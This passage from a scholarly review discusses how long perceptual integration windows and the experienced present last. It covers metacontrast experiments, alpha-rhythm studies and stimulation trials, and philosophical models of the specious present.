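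Observers answered near chance when asked about the central line and mostly correctly when asked about the later shift. If all three shifts had merged, the stream would have been leftward, and observers would have answered "left" whichever shift they were trying to report. The shift at 490 ms slightly influenced reports of the central one, so the separation was not quite perfect.

The experimenters then repeated the test with a straight central line, leaving only opposite shifts at 330 and 490 ms. Observers could report either shift. This rules out the explanation that the shift at 330 ms had failed to merge with the one at 490 ms only because the central shift had already cancelled it. It also shows that the window started with the stream and not with the first shift. In a longer display, shifts before 450 ms merged with one another, as did those after 450 ms, but the two groups mixed little.

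Unlike Stroud's moments, which follow a rhythm of their own, these windows have a boundary near 450 ms that depends on when the stream begins. The results therefore support separate episodes of processing, each started by a stimulus, and don't require a clock that divides all experience into frames. They come from small groups, eight to eleven observers in each main experiment, who chose between two buttons. An observer who presses each button half the time may see a straight line or something hard to classify. Vogelsang and colleagues suggest letting observers withhold a response or use a continuous scale, and perhaps rate their confidence.

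Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues also built a computer model that reproduced the results. Each line in the stream has its own memory box, in which evidence E builds up while the line is on the screen:

dE/dt = −E/τ + s

Here s is +1 for a shift in one direction, −1 for a shift in the other and 0 for a straight line, and τ is the time constant with which evidence leaks away. When the line disappears, the box closes and keeps its value. At the end of the window, which lasts 425 ms in most simulations, the model adds up the values in the boxes and passes the total to a network that decides between left and right. Because a closed box doesn't leak, two equal and opposite shifts within the same window cancel however far apart they are.

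The modellers put in the 425 ms figure, and the equation doesn't explain that value. If they doubled every rate in the model, halved the window and showed the stream at double speed, the model would give the same answers. The model therefore captures the boundary in human data, but nothing in it makes 425 ms special.

### What keeps a window open

In 2024 Vogelsang and colleagues tried to interrupt the windows by flashing a ring on the screen between two opposite shifts in the moving stream. The shifts still merged, almost exactly as much as they did without the ring. Earlier experiments had given similar results when an object hid part of the stream, and even when observers moved their eyes partway through.

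If the experimenters instead leave a gap in the stream by omitting a few lines, shifts before and after the gap no longer merge, perhaps because the visual system treats the two stretches as separate objects. Vogelsang and colleagues tested whether the gap also closes the window and starts a new one. They put shifts at the centre, in the eighth pair of lines and in the twelfth, and left out pairs four to six on the side the observers were watching. A new window starting after the gap would have contained both later shifts, which should have cancelled. The twelve observers could still report the shift in the twelfth pair about as well as without a gap. The window seems to have kept its original boundary even though shifts within it no longer merged across the gap.

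What starts a window is less clear. A bright square shown 200 ms before the stream had no effect on merging, although the researchers had expected a window, once started, to be hard to replace. They suggest that the stream starts its own window, or that the square's window has a very different length. Nobody has established when windows would begin outside the laboratory, where stimuli rarely appear suddenly after a blank screen.

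### A delayed percept

Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski (2016), in *Time Slices*, had already proposed a two-stage theory that would explain such findings. In the first stage, unconscious processing runs almost continuously, with fine resolution in time. When it has settled on an interpretation, the result becomes conscious all at once. The theory does not require percepts to come at regular intervals or last equally long. A percept occurs when brain activity reaches an attractor, a stable state towards which a changing system moves.

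The two-stage theory readily explains postdiction, in which a later stimulus changes how people perceive an earlier one. If a disc appears briefly and then a disc of another colour appears elsewhere, people see a single disc that moves across and changes colour halfway. They could not have seen the colour change before the second disc appeared, because nothing had yet determined the new colour. According to the theory, the brain first gathers information about both discs, then infers that one moving object best explains it, and only then produces the percept.

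Stronger evidence for a long delay comes from an experiment by Scharnowski and colleagues. They showed two lines with opposite shifts one after the other in the same place, for 60 ms altogether, and observers saw one line with a blended shift. A magnetic pulse applied to the back of the head could change the blend up to 400 ms later. Elliott and Giersch add that pulses at 45 to 90 ms weakened the influence of the first line, while pulses at 95 to 420 ms weakened the influence of the second. The brain evidently kept some information about the two lines separate long after they had disappeared, even though observers saw only one.

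Herzog and colleagues conclude that the percept cannot occur before about 400 ms in this experiment. A sceptic could reply that observers may have briefly experienced something earlier, and that the pulse changed what they remembered or could report. A sceptic could likewise claim that observers in metacontrast experienced each shift for an instant and then lost it. Both replies require experiences that observers cannot report even when they know what to look for and are trying to report it. This counts considerably against the replies, but the button presses don't rule them out.

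On the two-stage theory, duration is one of the features the brain works out. When a green line appears for 50 ms, the percept represents it as green and as lasting 50 ms. The percept itself doesn't have to last 50 ms, just as it doesn't have to be green. This is a version of the retentional model.

### The dispute over sliding windows

In 2018 Fekete and colleagues replied that a continuous theory could explain the same illusions if the brain pooled its input over a sliding window. Experience would be delayed but still continuous. Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog (2019), in *Building perception block by block*, answer with a simple case. Two discs flash one after the other in different places, and people see one disc moving. As the window slides forward, it contains first an empty screen, then one disc, then both discs, and finally only the later disc. If the sliding-window theory were right,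 people should see a stationary disc, then movement, then another stationary disc, but they see only the movement.

That is a good argument against a fixed-length window whose contents pass directly into experience. A continuous theory could add a rule that the brain withholds the single disc until it has determined whether another is coming. But the theory would then include a buffer and a decision about when to release its contents, which would make it much closer to the two-stage theory.

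Fekete and colleagues also argued that a change in experience requires a change in the brain. If someone sees a ball travel smoothly from one place to another, they wrote, the brain must change along with it, and discrete updates would have to occur roughly every 33 ms, which is too fast for the primary visual cortex. Doerig and colleagues agree that different experiences need different brain states, but deny that an experience of movement must consist of a series of them, because a single unchanging state could represent the whole path. They accept that, on their view, the experience of motion only seems to extend through time. Anyone who thinks experiences really do unfold over time, as the extensional model holds, will reject this, and metacontrast results could not settle the disagreement.

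White's review, which found no evidence that clearly supports discrete frames, appeared before the experiments with shifts at 0, 330 and 490 ms, but some of its objections still apply. If new information arrives just after an update, the brain must store it until the next one, and it is unclear why the same information is unconscious while stored but conscious after the update. Herzog and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call speculative. Reaching an attractor may trigger a signal that spreads the content through the brain, or attractor states may simply be the conscious states. White also asks why perception would wait when people need up-to-date information. Herzog and colleagues reply that many visual problems take time to solve, and that reflexes and other rapid actions can occur without a conscious percept.

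White proposes a test for frames that cover perception more generally. Experimenters could scramble the order of a stream of input over stretches of 30 to 200 ms. If the brain organises its input into frames of a certain length, perception should suddenly get much worse once the scrambled stretches exceed that length.

### Updates and gaps

"Discrete" can mean that the content of experience changes in jumps, or that experience itself stops and starts. Herzog and colleagues' comparison of perception with a digital watch fits the first meaning. The watch counts the rapid vibrations of a crystal but changes its display only once a minute, and it keeps showing the old time in between. Experience that stopped and started would be more like a room under a strobe lamp, which goes dark between flashes.

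The metacontrast results support jumps in content, at least for the features of an object in that task, but provide no evidence of gaps. Observers report the shift that emerges from a window, and the task doesn't show what they experience while the visual system is still collecting information. Herzog and colleagues leave open whether the previous percept lasts until the next one replaces it or each percept is momentary, with nothing in between. Kozma and Freeman proposed, based on brain recordings, that "shutters" of about 20 ms interrupt perception between frames, but White notes that they offer no perceptual evidence for this.

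If experience had gaps, people would not notice them, because they would experience nothing during a gap. *New methods for oscillation analyses push new theories of discrete cognition* reasonably points out that people do not see a series of still images separated by blanks, but a blank image would be an experience of darkness, not a gap in experience. Introspection is a better guide to jumps in content. A patient known as L.M. lost the ability to see movement after brain damage. Tea poured into a cup looked to her like a frozen glacier, and people in a room were suddenly in one place or another. She could plainly notice these jumps. Ordinary vision looks smooth, so any updates in other people must either be too fine to notice or include information about movement.

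Whether percepts jump from one to the next or have gaps between them affects what a 450 ms window could reveal about how long an experience lasts. If each percept lasts until the next arrives, and windows of 450 ms follow one another, percepts would also last about 450 ms by the clock. If percepts are momentary, the same windows could produce experiences of a few milliseconds separated by long gaps. Observers would give the same answers in both cases. Herzog and colleagues describe the 400 ms in the magnetic-pulse experiment as a lower bound on the minimal duration of a percept, but it more directly measures how late the brain's processing can still be changed, which may differ from how long the resulting percept lasts.

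Someone who holds the existence version of the absolute-time view therefore cannot take 450 ms as the minimum length of an experience. They could instead say that an experience needs a certain amount of clock time for unconscious preparation, but that time varies between observers and, as earlier work by Vogelsang and colleagues indicates, with processing load. On the two-stage theory, preparation ends when the brain has settled on an interpretation, so a brain whose processes all ran faster should finish sooner. None of these experiments changed the overall speed of the observers' brains, and the theory does not specify how long the resulting percept would last or seem to last.

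## Brain rhythms and the pace of perception

If the brain combines its input over limited stretches of time, something must determine how long each stretch lasts. One candidate appears in the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of small voltages on the scalp. Over the visual areas at the back of the head, the voltage rises and falls about ten times a second, most clearly when a person sits with closed eyes. Researchers call this the alpha rhythm and usually place it between 8 and 12 or 13 cycles a second (hertz, Hz). It arises when large groups of neurons become more and less excitable in step. Each cycle takes about 100 ms, which is close to many of the integration windows measured with flashes and beeps. Since the 1960s, some psychologists have suspected that one cycle is one window.

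### One cycle, one window

*New methods for oscillation analyses push new theories of discrete cognition* describes a version of the hypothesis in which the brain combines two signals that arrive within one cycle and separates two that arrive in different cycles. Suppose two very brief flashes come g ms apart, the first at a random point in a cycle lasting T ms. If g is shorter than T, the chance that both fall in the same cycle is 1 − g/T. For a 40 ms gap, that is 68% at 8 Hz, where a cycle lasts 125 ms, and 52% at 12 Hz, where it lasts 83 ms. The flashes fall in different cycles half the time when the gap is half a cycle, which is about 63 ms at 8 Hz and 42 ms at 12 Hz. People with faster rhythms should therefore have lower fusion thresholds.

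Kristofferson reported a link of this kind in 1967. In *Alpha-Band Frequency and Temporal Windows in Perception*, Samaha and Romei describe his experiments. People were presented with two pairs, each made up of a light and a sound, and had to pick the pair in which the light and sound ended at different times. Those with longer alpha cycles needed a larger gap between the two endings. The correlation was 0.64 among eight people and 0.74 among thirteen.

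Samaha and Postle (2015), in *The Speed of Alpha-Band Oscillations Predicts the Temporal Resolution of Visual Perception*, used flashes alone. They showed either two 40 ms flashes, 10 to 50 ms apart, or a single flash as long as the whole pair, so that participants could not use total length as a clue. Among the 20 people whose data they analysed, those with faster rhythms had lower thresholds. The rank correlation was −0.50 with the rhythm measured while their eyes were closed, and −0.61 with the rhythm measured just before the flashes. (At −1, a person with a faster rhythm would always have a lower threshold.) Tired participants also did worse, but the relationship remained after adjustment for age and fatigue.

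In the same person, the rhythm also ran faster before correct answers than before wrong ones, but only by a few hundredths of a hertz. At about 10.5 Hz, a change of 0.04 Hz shortens the cycle by less than half a millisecond, which could hardly turn one perceived flash into two. Samaha and Postle suggest that the EEG combines signals from neurons whose rhythm changes during the task with signals from others whose rhythm doesn't, which would make the change look smaller than it is.

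Even a solid correlation with two-flash thresholds would not prove that flashes within one cycle merge. Neurons may instead respond poorly during part of each cycle, so that a person misses one flash. Samaha and Postle acknowledge that two identical flashes cannot distinguish these possibilities, and suggest using two gratings with different orientations. People would see a grid if the gratings merged, but only one grating if they missed the other. The difference matters because a missed flash would not show how long the brain collects information for one percept.

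Cecere, Rees and Romei (2015), in *Individual Differences in Alpha Frequency Drive Crossmodal Illusory Perception*, used an illusion in which a single flash accompanied by two beeps looks like two flashes. They flashed a white disc for 12 ms with the first beep and played the second beep 36 to 204 ms later. The illusion was common at short gaps between the beeps and became rarer at longer ones, with the transition at about 100 ms on average. Among the 22 participants, those with longer alpha cycles tended to have transitions at longer gaps (a correlation of 0.70). The transition point did not correlate with the frequencies of slower or faster rhythms, or with the strength of the alpha rhythm. Cecere and colleagues propose that each beep resets the alpha rhythm and makes the visual cortex more excitable, so that the second beep reactivates the fading response to the flash. If so, the alpha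 cycle limits how long one event can influence another, which may differ from how long an experience lasts.

### Null results and the meta-analysis

The most direct challenge came from Buergers and Noppeney (2022), in *The role of alpha oscillations in temporal binding*. They tested 20 people over several days, showing them one or two flashes with no sound, one sound or two. They measured how well participants could tell one flash from two (their sensitivity) separately from their bias towards one of the answers. Alpha frequency predicted neither sensitivity nor bias, whether they compared different people or changes in one person's rhythm just before the flashes.

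Samaha and Romei responded with a meta-analysis of 27 experiments on sight or on sight and sound together. Each had co-written one of the influential positive studies, but they published their data and an online tool that lets anyone change which experiments are included. The average correlation in every experiment was in the predicted direction, ranging from 0.09 to 0.85. The combined estimate was 0.46, with a 95% interval of 0.39 to 0.53. Squaring 0.46 gives 0.21, so differences in alpha frequency would account for about a fifth of the variation in people's performance.

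An experiment with 20 people would have only slightly better than even odds of detecting a correlation of this size at the usual threshold for significance. Buergers and Noppeney could therefore have missed a real correlation across people, and the large correlations found in early, small studies seem likely to be overestimates. Publication bias could also have raised the average, though Samaha and Romei calculate that it would take 252 unpublished experiments averaging no correlation to make the effect negligible. When they counted all 75 reported correlations separately, 27 of which came from Buergers and Noppeney's single group, the estimate fell to 0.31.

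Samaha and Romei also criticise details of the 2022 experiment. The flashes appeared 15 degrees to the left, roughly at the left eye's blind spot, so some participants may have been using only one eye. In one condition, 7 of 19 people had thresholds at the longest gap tested, which suggests that the gaps did not cover their range. These doubts about the comparison between people are reasonable, but they explain less about the failure to find any effect of changes within a person. For that test, the experiment had many trials and, as Samaha and Romei concede, considerably more statistical power.

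Newer results are similarly divided. *Alpha-band oscillations and visual temporal resolution* (2024) only partly replicated Samaha and Postle's findings. *No Evidence That Resting‐State Individual Alpha Frequency Represents a Mechanism* (2025) accepts the evidence from two flashes but found no sign that the rhythm underlies motion-position illusions, the family that includes the flash-lag effect. By contrast, *Parietal alpha frequency shapes own-body perception* (2026) found that faster rhythms went with narrower windows for combining bodily signals from different senses, and the result held for a measure of sensitivity that excludes bias. In *An #EEGManyLabs study to test the role of the alpha phase*, Ruzzoli, Torralba Cuello and colleagues set out a replication across many laboratories, but it concerns the point in the cycle at which a stimulus arrives, so a clear result would still leave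 the role of frequency open.

### What a faster alpha rhythm indicates

Uncertainty about what alpha frequency measures may be a bigger problem for the hypothesis than the size of the effect. People with faster alpha rhythms also tend to do better on various tests of processing speed and cognitive performance, so the rhythm might reflect a generally faster brain without setting any integration window. Menétrey, Roinishvili and colleagues (2024), in *Alpha peak frequency affects visual performance beyond temporal resolution*, studied backward masking in 79 healthy people and 121 people with schizophrenia, who tend to have slower rhythms. They included gaps too long for both stimuli to fall within one alpha cycle, and still conclude that alpha frequency affects performance.

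Patients with hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver disease, show a similar pattern, with slower alpha rhythms and a lower critical flicker-fusion frequency, the rate above which a flickering light looks steady. Three studies that pooled patients with healthy people found correlations of 0.33 to 0.6 between the two measures, but the illness may lower each independently. Morrow, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Individual alpha frequency predicts the sensitivity of time perception*, found almost no relationship in 55 young adults (a rank correlation of −0.09). A sample of that size would probably have detected a correlation near 0.45.

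*Individual alpha frequency appears unrelated to the latency of early visual responses* (2023) reports that people with faster alpha rhythms do not have earlier first visual responses. Those responses should come earlier if a faster rhythm meant that everything in the visual system ran faster, so alpha frequency probably doesn't measure overall neural speed, at least in healthy people. It could still track the pace of later processing.

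The alpha peak in an EEG may not be the frequency of a single rhythm. *The compositional nature of the human alpha rhythm* (Pascucci, 2026) identifies three stable components with different sources in the cortex, whose relative contributions determine the peak. Two people with peaks at 9 and 11 Hz might then have the same components in different proportions, in which case dividing 1000 by the peak frequency would not give the length in milliseconds of any cycle in their brains.

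The hypothesis also fits some senses better than others. *Beyond the Peak* (2017) found no correlation between people's ability to separate touches and the peak frequencies of rhythms in the part of the cortex that handles touch. In a version of the double-flash illusion that uses touches instead of beeps, the illusion correlated with the frequency of the beta rhythm (about 15 to 30 Hz), not alpha. Even with flashes and beeps, Noguchi found that alpha frequency predicted how readily two beeps made one flash look like two, while beta frequency predicted how readily one beep made two flashes look like one. If rhythms do set integration windows, different rhythms appear to set different ones, so there is no reason to single out 100 ms as the length of a moment of experience.

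### Stimulation that shifts the rhythm

A correlation across people doesn't show whether the rhythm causes anything, so several groups have tried to change the rhythm itself. The usual method is transcranial alternating current stimulation (tACS), which passes a weak alternating current through electrodes on the scalp. If neurons tend to follow the current, one that alternates slightly faster than a person's own rhythm should speed that rhythm up.

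Cecere and colleagues gave 12 people alternating-current brain stimulation during the double-flash task. The window for the illusion averaged 97.9 ms when the current matched a person's own alpha frequency, 92.7 ms when it was 2 Hz faster and 106.4 ms when it was 2 Hz slower. The current changed how often people saw the illusion only at gaps near 100 ms, so it had not made them more or less prone to the illusion in general.

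These shifts go in the predicted direction but are small. For someone with a 10 Hz rhythm, a full change of 2 Hz would shorten the cycle from 100 to 83 ms or lengthen it to 125 ms. The windows moved about a third as far. The current may have shifted the rhythm only partly, or the window may depend only partly on the rhythm. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because the researchers compared each person's window with the frequency that the current should have produced, not with a recording of the brain's actual rhythm. The statistical tests were also one-sided, and the narrowing at the faster frequency would not have passed a two-sided test.

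Minami and Amano obtained a related effect with a moving shape whose edge seems to jitter. *The Effect of Alpha tACS on the Temporal Resolution of Visual Perception* (2020) describes how the rate of the illusory jitter changed with the frequency of the current. Neri, Catrambone and colleagues (2025) altered people's detection of another illusion with a current at each person's own alpha frequency (*Individual alpha frequency tACS modifies the detection of space–time optical illusion*).

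Rhythmic lights and sounds can also shift brain rhythms, without any electrical current. Ronconi, Busch and Melcher (2018), in *Alpha-band sensory entrainment alters the duration of temporal windows in visual perception*, played people a rhythm 2 Hz above or below their own alpha rhythm before each test display. Their accuracy then rose and fell more quickly after the faster rhythm than after the slower one. But an earlier experiment in *The Role of Oscillatory Phase in Determining the Temporal Organization of Perception* (2017) compared rhythms of 8.5 and 11.5 Hz and found that people separated flashes somewhat better after the slower one, a marginal difference opposite to the predicted direction. A second experiment in that paper came closer to the prediction but found only a tendency.

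People may also adjust the rhythm. Wutz and colleagues showed people the same pair of displays with instructions that required them either to combine the two or to keep them apart. Alpha frequency was lower when people had to combine them. If the rhythm sets the window, this suggests that the brain partly controls the window's length and that the length varies even within one person.

The evidence from stimulation is therefore encouraging but limited, because the studies tested small groups and offer little confirmation that the rhythm changed as intended. *Alpha oscillations and temporal binding windows in perception* (2024) criticises the ambiguity of the designs and the wide variation in how researchers analyse their data.

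### Whether a faster rhythm lengthens judged duration

The rhythm might also act as the pacemaker of an internal clock. Mioni, Shelp and colleagues (2020), in *Modulation of Individual Alpha Frequency with tACS shifts Time Perception*, taught 18 people to recognise a duration of 600 ms. The participants then saw a grey circle for 300 to 900 ms and said whether it had lasted as long as the standard, while receiving a current at their own alpha frequency or 2 Hz above or below it. If the brain counts alpha cycles, 600 ms is six cycles at 10 Hz. Six cycles take 500 ms at 12 Hz and 750 ms at 8 Hz, so circles shown for those durations should seem to match the standard.

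The judgements moved in that direction. Those made under the fastest and slowest currents differed by 0.68 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect, but neither set differed significantly from those made under the current at a person's own frequency. Precision did not change. The experiment depends on people learning the standard at their ordinary pace and comparing new durations with it at an altered one. They saw some reminders of the standard during stimulation, but the researchers thought these were too few to retrain them. Someone who had learned the standard under the faster rhythm would have stored about seven cycles instead of six, and should have shown no shift.

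Mokhtarinejad, Tavakoli and Ghaderi (2024), in *Exploring the correlation and causation between alpha oscillations and one-second time perception*, used a similar task with a one-second standard and found no significant effect of stimulation. Participants with faster rhythms were more precise, but they didn't judge the intervals to be longer.

Morrow and colleagues found the same pattern in their 55 participants, who judged how long a dot had stayed on the screen. Participants with faster rhythms gave less variable estimates (a rank correlation of −0.30), but rhythm speed had no detectable relationship with the average estimate. One interpretation is that a faster rhythm provides more samples per second, which makes durations easier to tell apart but doesn't make them seem longer. The average estimates are only weak evidence that durations didn't seem longer, because either of two things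 would hide a difference in how long the dot felt. People with fast rhythms have learned what a second is with those rhythms, and the practice trials showed participants the correct durations.

The evidence on retrospective estimates is unstable in another way. An earlier study found that people who spent more time in bursts of alpha activity at rest later gave longer estimates of how much time had passed. *Spontaneous Oscillatory Activity in Episodic Timing* (2026) replicated this when people gave their estimates before doing anything else, but not after about 90 minutes of timing tasks.

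### How long brain activity lasts while a person sees something

A rhythm might indicate how often experience is updated without indicating whether the underlying brain activity lasts as long as the experience. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Cogitate Consortium, 2025) tested the two theories' competing predictions about how long this activity lasts. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions beforehand, and the consortium preregistered them. The 256 participants saw faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds while researchers recorded their brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, magnetic sensors around the head or, in some patients, electrodes inside the skull.

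Integrated information theory identifies an experience with the causal organisation of the system that has it. Its supporters predicted that activity at the back of the cortex would continue for as long as a person saw the image. According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely through a network in which the prefrontal cortex is important. Its supporters predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the image appeared and another when it disappeared, with no need for sustained activity in between. On the workspace theory, a person could see a face for 1.5 seconds even though the activity that made it conscious lasted only a fraction of that time.

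The recordings showed sustained responses in occipital and lateral temporal areas, at the back and side of the brain, that reflected how long the image had been on the screen. The predicted burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when the image disappeared was generally missing. These results favour integrated information theory on duration, but the researchers did not find the sustained synchronisation within the back of the cortex that the theory also predicted.

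Sustained activity during a sustained image fits the idea that an experience lasts as long as its neural basis, but it would also be expected if the visual areas simply responded for as long as light from the image reached the eye. Every image was easy to see, so the stimulus and the experience presumably varied in length together, and the test could not show which of them the activity followed. A workspace theorist could also reply that participants had little reason to notice when an image vanished. Because the shortest image lasted half a second, the result does not establish a minimum duration for an experience.

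### If the alpha link is real

If better experiments confirmed that one integration window in vision is one alpha cycle, the window would have no fixed length. It would last 125 ms in a person with an 8 Hz rhythm and 83 ms in a person with a 12 Hz rhythm. To explain its length, researchers would have to explain the speed of the rhythm, which presumably depends on how quickly neurons respond and how long signals take to travel between them. If all of those processes ran twice as fast, a 10 Hz rhythm would become a 20 Hz rhythm and the window would shrink from 100 to 50 ms, but it would still be one cycle long.

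The relative-time and absolute-time views would still disagree about what that faster brain experienced. Stimulation cannot settle this disagreement even when it works, because it speeds up one rhythm while leaving most of the brain at its usual pace. The window then gets shorter relative to the person's other neural processes, and both views allow such a change to alter experience. A person who separated two flashes more easily, or judged a circle to have lasted longer, would therefore be showing the effect of speeding up one process relative to the others.

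## How long the experienced present lasts

Most windows researchers have measured with flashes, beeps and brain recordings are shorter than half a second. The specious present is usually thought to last longer, but estimates of its length run from 300 ms to 12 seconds. They differ so much partly because they rest on measurements of different things, and partly because philosophers disagree about what it is to experience a stretch of time.

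### From Clay to James

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought that, strictly speaking, nobody perceives movement. He argued that the present is an indivisible point between past and future, so the senses take in only what is there at that point, and memory supplies the rest. The opposite view, that of the "specious present", got its name from *The Alternative*, an anonymous book of 1882. Andersen, in *The Development of the 'Specious Present' and James' Views on Temporal Experience*, identifies its author as E. Robert Kelly, a retired cigar manufacturer in Boston whose son was a friend of William James. James quoted the book in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) but called its author "E. R. Clay", and scholars kept using that name for more than a century.

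Kelly observed that all the notes in a bar of a song seem to the listener to be present, although most are already over. He called this present "specious" because what appears in it is really the recent past. James agreed, and compared the present to a saddle with some breadth, from which we look backwards and forwards. On his account, people perceive a short interval as a whole, rather than perceiving its beginning, then its end, and inferring that time has passed.

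James thought the core of this present lasted about a dozen seconds, with a vaguer fringe of up to a minute. He took the figure from experiments by Dietze in which people heard a rapid series of sounds and then recalled it. Similar experiments by Wundt gave 3.6 to 6 seconds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that these experiments tested memory for sounds that had finished, not how much a person can hear at once. James's long present also fits badly with his image of the present as a saddle from which we look forward as well as back in time. Taken literally, the two together would mean that a sprinter was dimly aware of the starting gun well before it fired.

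### Three notes, three models

Someone sings do, re, mi, and each note lasts a third of a second. A listener hears re follow do, which seems to require more than hearing do and then hearing re. The philosopher Barry Dainton imagines five people standing in a row beside a tennis court with their eyes shut, each opening them for an instant in turn. Five experiences occur in succession, but nobody sees the ball move. Dainton's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Temporal Consciousness* (2010), sorts accounts of how people experience change into three models.

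On the cinematic model, the listener hears only the sound of the moment, so do and re have gone from experience by the time mi sounds. Philippe Chuard, who defends a version of this model, accepts that we seem to hear the notes succeed one another but denies that we really do. He explains the appearance by the speed of the sequence, the gradual changes in what each snapshot contains, our memories of earlier snapshots and our failure to notice small gaps. He can therefore answer the tennis example, since the five spectators don't share any memories. His critics reply that memories are much fainter than perceptions, and that hearing a tune is not like hearing one note while remembering two others.

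On the retentional model, the listener has a single momentary experience when mi sounds, and that experience presents mi as happening now, re as just past and do as slightly further past. In Lee's variant, the experience is very brief but not instantaneous. Edmund Husserl called the traces of the earlier notes retentions and distinguished them from ordinary memories. He added protentions, which are expectations of what is coming and may be no more than an openness to something coming next. A moment later, the listener has a new experience in which mi is retained too. The second that the notes take up is therefore part of what the experience represents. *No Mere Illusion* (2025) defends this model.

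On the extensional model, the experience of the three notes itself lasts a second. It has parts, and the hearing of do really comes before the hearing of re. When William Stern proposed this in 1897, most psychologists assumed that things can be experienced together only if they are in consciousness at the same time, an assumption Stern called a dogma.

His proposal seems to imply that we hear some notes twice. If a listener can take in three notes at once, then when fa follows do-re-mi, an experience of do-re-mi gives way to one of re-mi-fa, and re and mi are in both. Bertrand Russell in 1915, and later John Foster, avoided this by letting the two experiences overlap, so that they share a single hearing of re and mi. It follows that do is experienced together with re, and re with fa, but do is not experienced together with fa. If this relation did carry over from one note to the next, everything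 you had heard since waking up would still be present.

Defenders of the two models also disagree about illusions in which later events change how earlier ones seem. Geldard and Sherrick tapped people five times at the wrist, five times further up the arm and five times at the elbow. People felt the taps move up the arm in even steps, although at the time of the second tap they had not yet been tapped beyond the wrist. Rick Grush, a retentionalist, thinks people first feel the second tap at the wrist, but the brain then revises its estimate, and a slightly later experience presents that tap as further up the arm. On his account, people report only the revised version because they do not remember the first. Dainton suggests instead that the brain produces no experience until it has a consistent interpretation of the taps. Grush objects that the brain would then have to delay experience all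 the time, in every sense, which would be a disadvantage.

### The mirroring principle

The extensional model fits the principle that an experience has the same timing as what it presents. Izchak Miller formulated this in 1984 as the claim that a content and the act of presenting it occupy the same interval. If do, re and mi seem to fill a second, hearing them takes a second, and if do seems to come first, the listener hears it first. Retentionalists start from a rival principle, that a person can be aware of a succession only by being aware of it at one moment.

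Ian Phillips has given the best-known argument for mirroring. He claims that you can find out by reflection how your experience unfolds only by attending to how the things you are experiencing seem to unfold. If a series of notes seems to be spread over a second, your hearing of them will also seem to be spread over a second. Phillips adds that experience cannot be systematically misleading about its own nature, so the hearing must really be spread over that time.

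Retentionalists can reply that representations often lack the properties they represent, just as the word "red" doesn't have to be red. Phillips answers that time is a special case, because nobody thinks their experience of a tomato is red, whereas everyone takes their experience to occur in time. That is a fair point, but his argument depends on the claim that experience can't mislead us about itself, and the point doesn't support that claim. If a momentary state represented three notes as spread over a second, it would presumably seem to the person having it just like an extended experience, so they couldn't distinguish the two by introspection.

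Experiments have not settled the matter either. Gerardo Viera cites cases in which a flash shortly after a button press seems closer to the press than it was, or even seems to come before it. He concludes that mirroring sometimes fails, and that neither model covers all temporal experience. But on Phillips's version, experience matches the *apparent* order of events. To refute that, an experimenter would have to show that someone experienced the press first while it seemed to come second, and nobody can time the experience separately from how things seem. Arstila, in *The Time of Experience and the Experience of Time*, distinguishes whether an experience matches its content from whether either matches the timing of the underlying brain activity.

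### Seven estimates

The following estimates all appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

| Length | Proposed by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 300 ms | Galen Strawson | Reflection on experience |
| 500 ms or less | Barry Dainton | Reflection on experience |
| 750 ms | Vittorio Benussi | Experiments with very brief displays, on the longest change people take in as a unit |
| 1–1.5 s | Michael Lockwood | Reflection on experience |
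| 2–3 s | Ernst Pöppel | Several kinds of experiment on timing, rhythm and perception |
| Up to 5 s | Paul Fraisse | Review of research on perceived duration |
| About 12 s | William James | Dietze's experiments on recalling series of sounds |

The philosophers' figures are tentative. *Explanation in theories of the specious present* (Arstila, 2023) cites later work in which Dainton gives half a second to a second. Benussi, an early twentieth-century psychologist, came closest to measuring what the philosophers have in mind, because he was looking for the longest change that a person can grasp in one act. He put it at 750 ms. Older books also give this figure on weaker evidence, because followers of Wundt found in the 1880s that people judged intervals of about that length most accurately. Judging an interval accurately does not show that a person experiences it as a whole, and later attempts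 to replicate the result failed.

The encyclopedia suggests a rough method in which people listen to three seconds of steady noise and judge how much shorter their present is. If most people answered "about half", a typical specious present would last about 1.5 seconds. But the present has no audible edges, so it is hard to know what people would be comparing with the noise. *How long is now?* (Roselli, 2019) proposes defining and measuring the specious present by our capacity to act and react. This would give experimenters something definite to time, although the result would presumably depend on how quickly a person's nerves and muscles work.

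### The evidence for three seconds

Pöppel proposed that the brain automatically binds events into units of two to three seconds, whatever their content, and claimed that many different experiments converge on this figure. Papers still repeat this claim, including *Becoming, Duration, and the Evolving Block Universe* (2026). But White (2017), in *The three-second "subjective present"*, reviewed each kind of experiment and found that they do not converge.

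One kind of experiment tests how well people reproduce durations. They see or hear something for a set time, then try to match that time, for instance by holding down a button. Pöppel cited studies as showing that people are accurate up to about three seconds and reproduce longer durations as too short. White examined the data and found that underestimation grew steadily with duration, with no clear break at three seconds.

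Two other studies are more favourable to Pöppel. In 1930 Woodrow found that people's reproductions varied by 8 to 10% for durations of up to two seconds and by 16 to 17% for longer ones, which they said felt like guesswork. In 2007 Ulbrich and colleagues gave people a second task at the same time. Those with better working memory did better at the longer durations but not at one or two seconds, as if short durations needed no effort. However, three other groups found that a second task affected short and long durations about equally. It should not affect an automatic process, so these results count against an automatic window of three seconds.

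Evidence from tapping along to a beat is also mixed. When Mates and colleagues played tones up to 1.8 seconds apart, people tended to tap slightly early, which shows that they were predicting the beat. With longer gaps they often tapped late, as if waiting to hear it. But when Repp and Doggett told people to keep predicting, they could, and their timing became less regular only gradually as the gaps grew. People seem to switch to waiting because it is easier, not because the gap is longer than an integration window.

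Further evidence comes from how people group the identical clicks of a metronome, hearing some as stressed. If the brain had a fixed window of three seconds, a group should contain about three clicks at one click a second and about fifteen at five clicks a second. Szelag and colleagues found that groups lasted about 2.9 seconds at the slow rate, as predicted, but only about one second, or roughly five clicks, at the fast rate. Several studies since 1894 have found that grouping becomes difficult once the clicks are more than about 1.5 seconds apart. White thinks the best current explanation is that circuits in the auditory system oscillate in time with the beat and cannot follow very slow beats.

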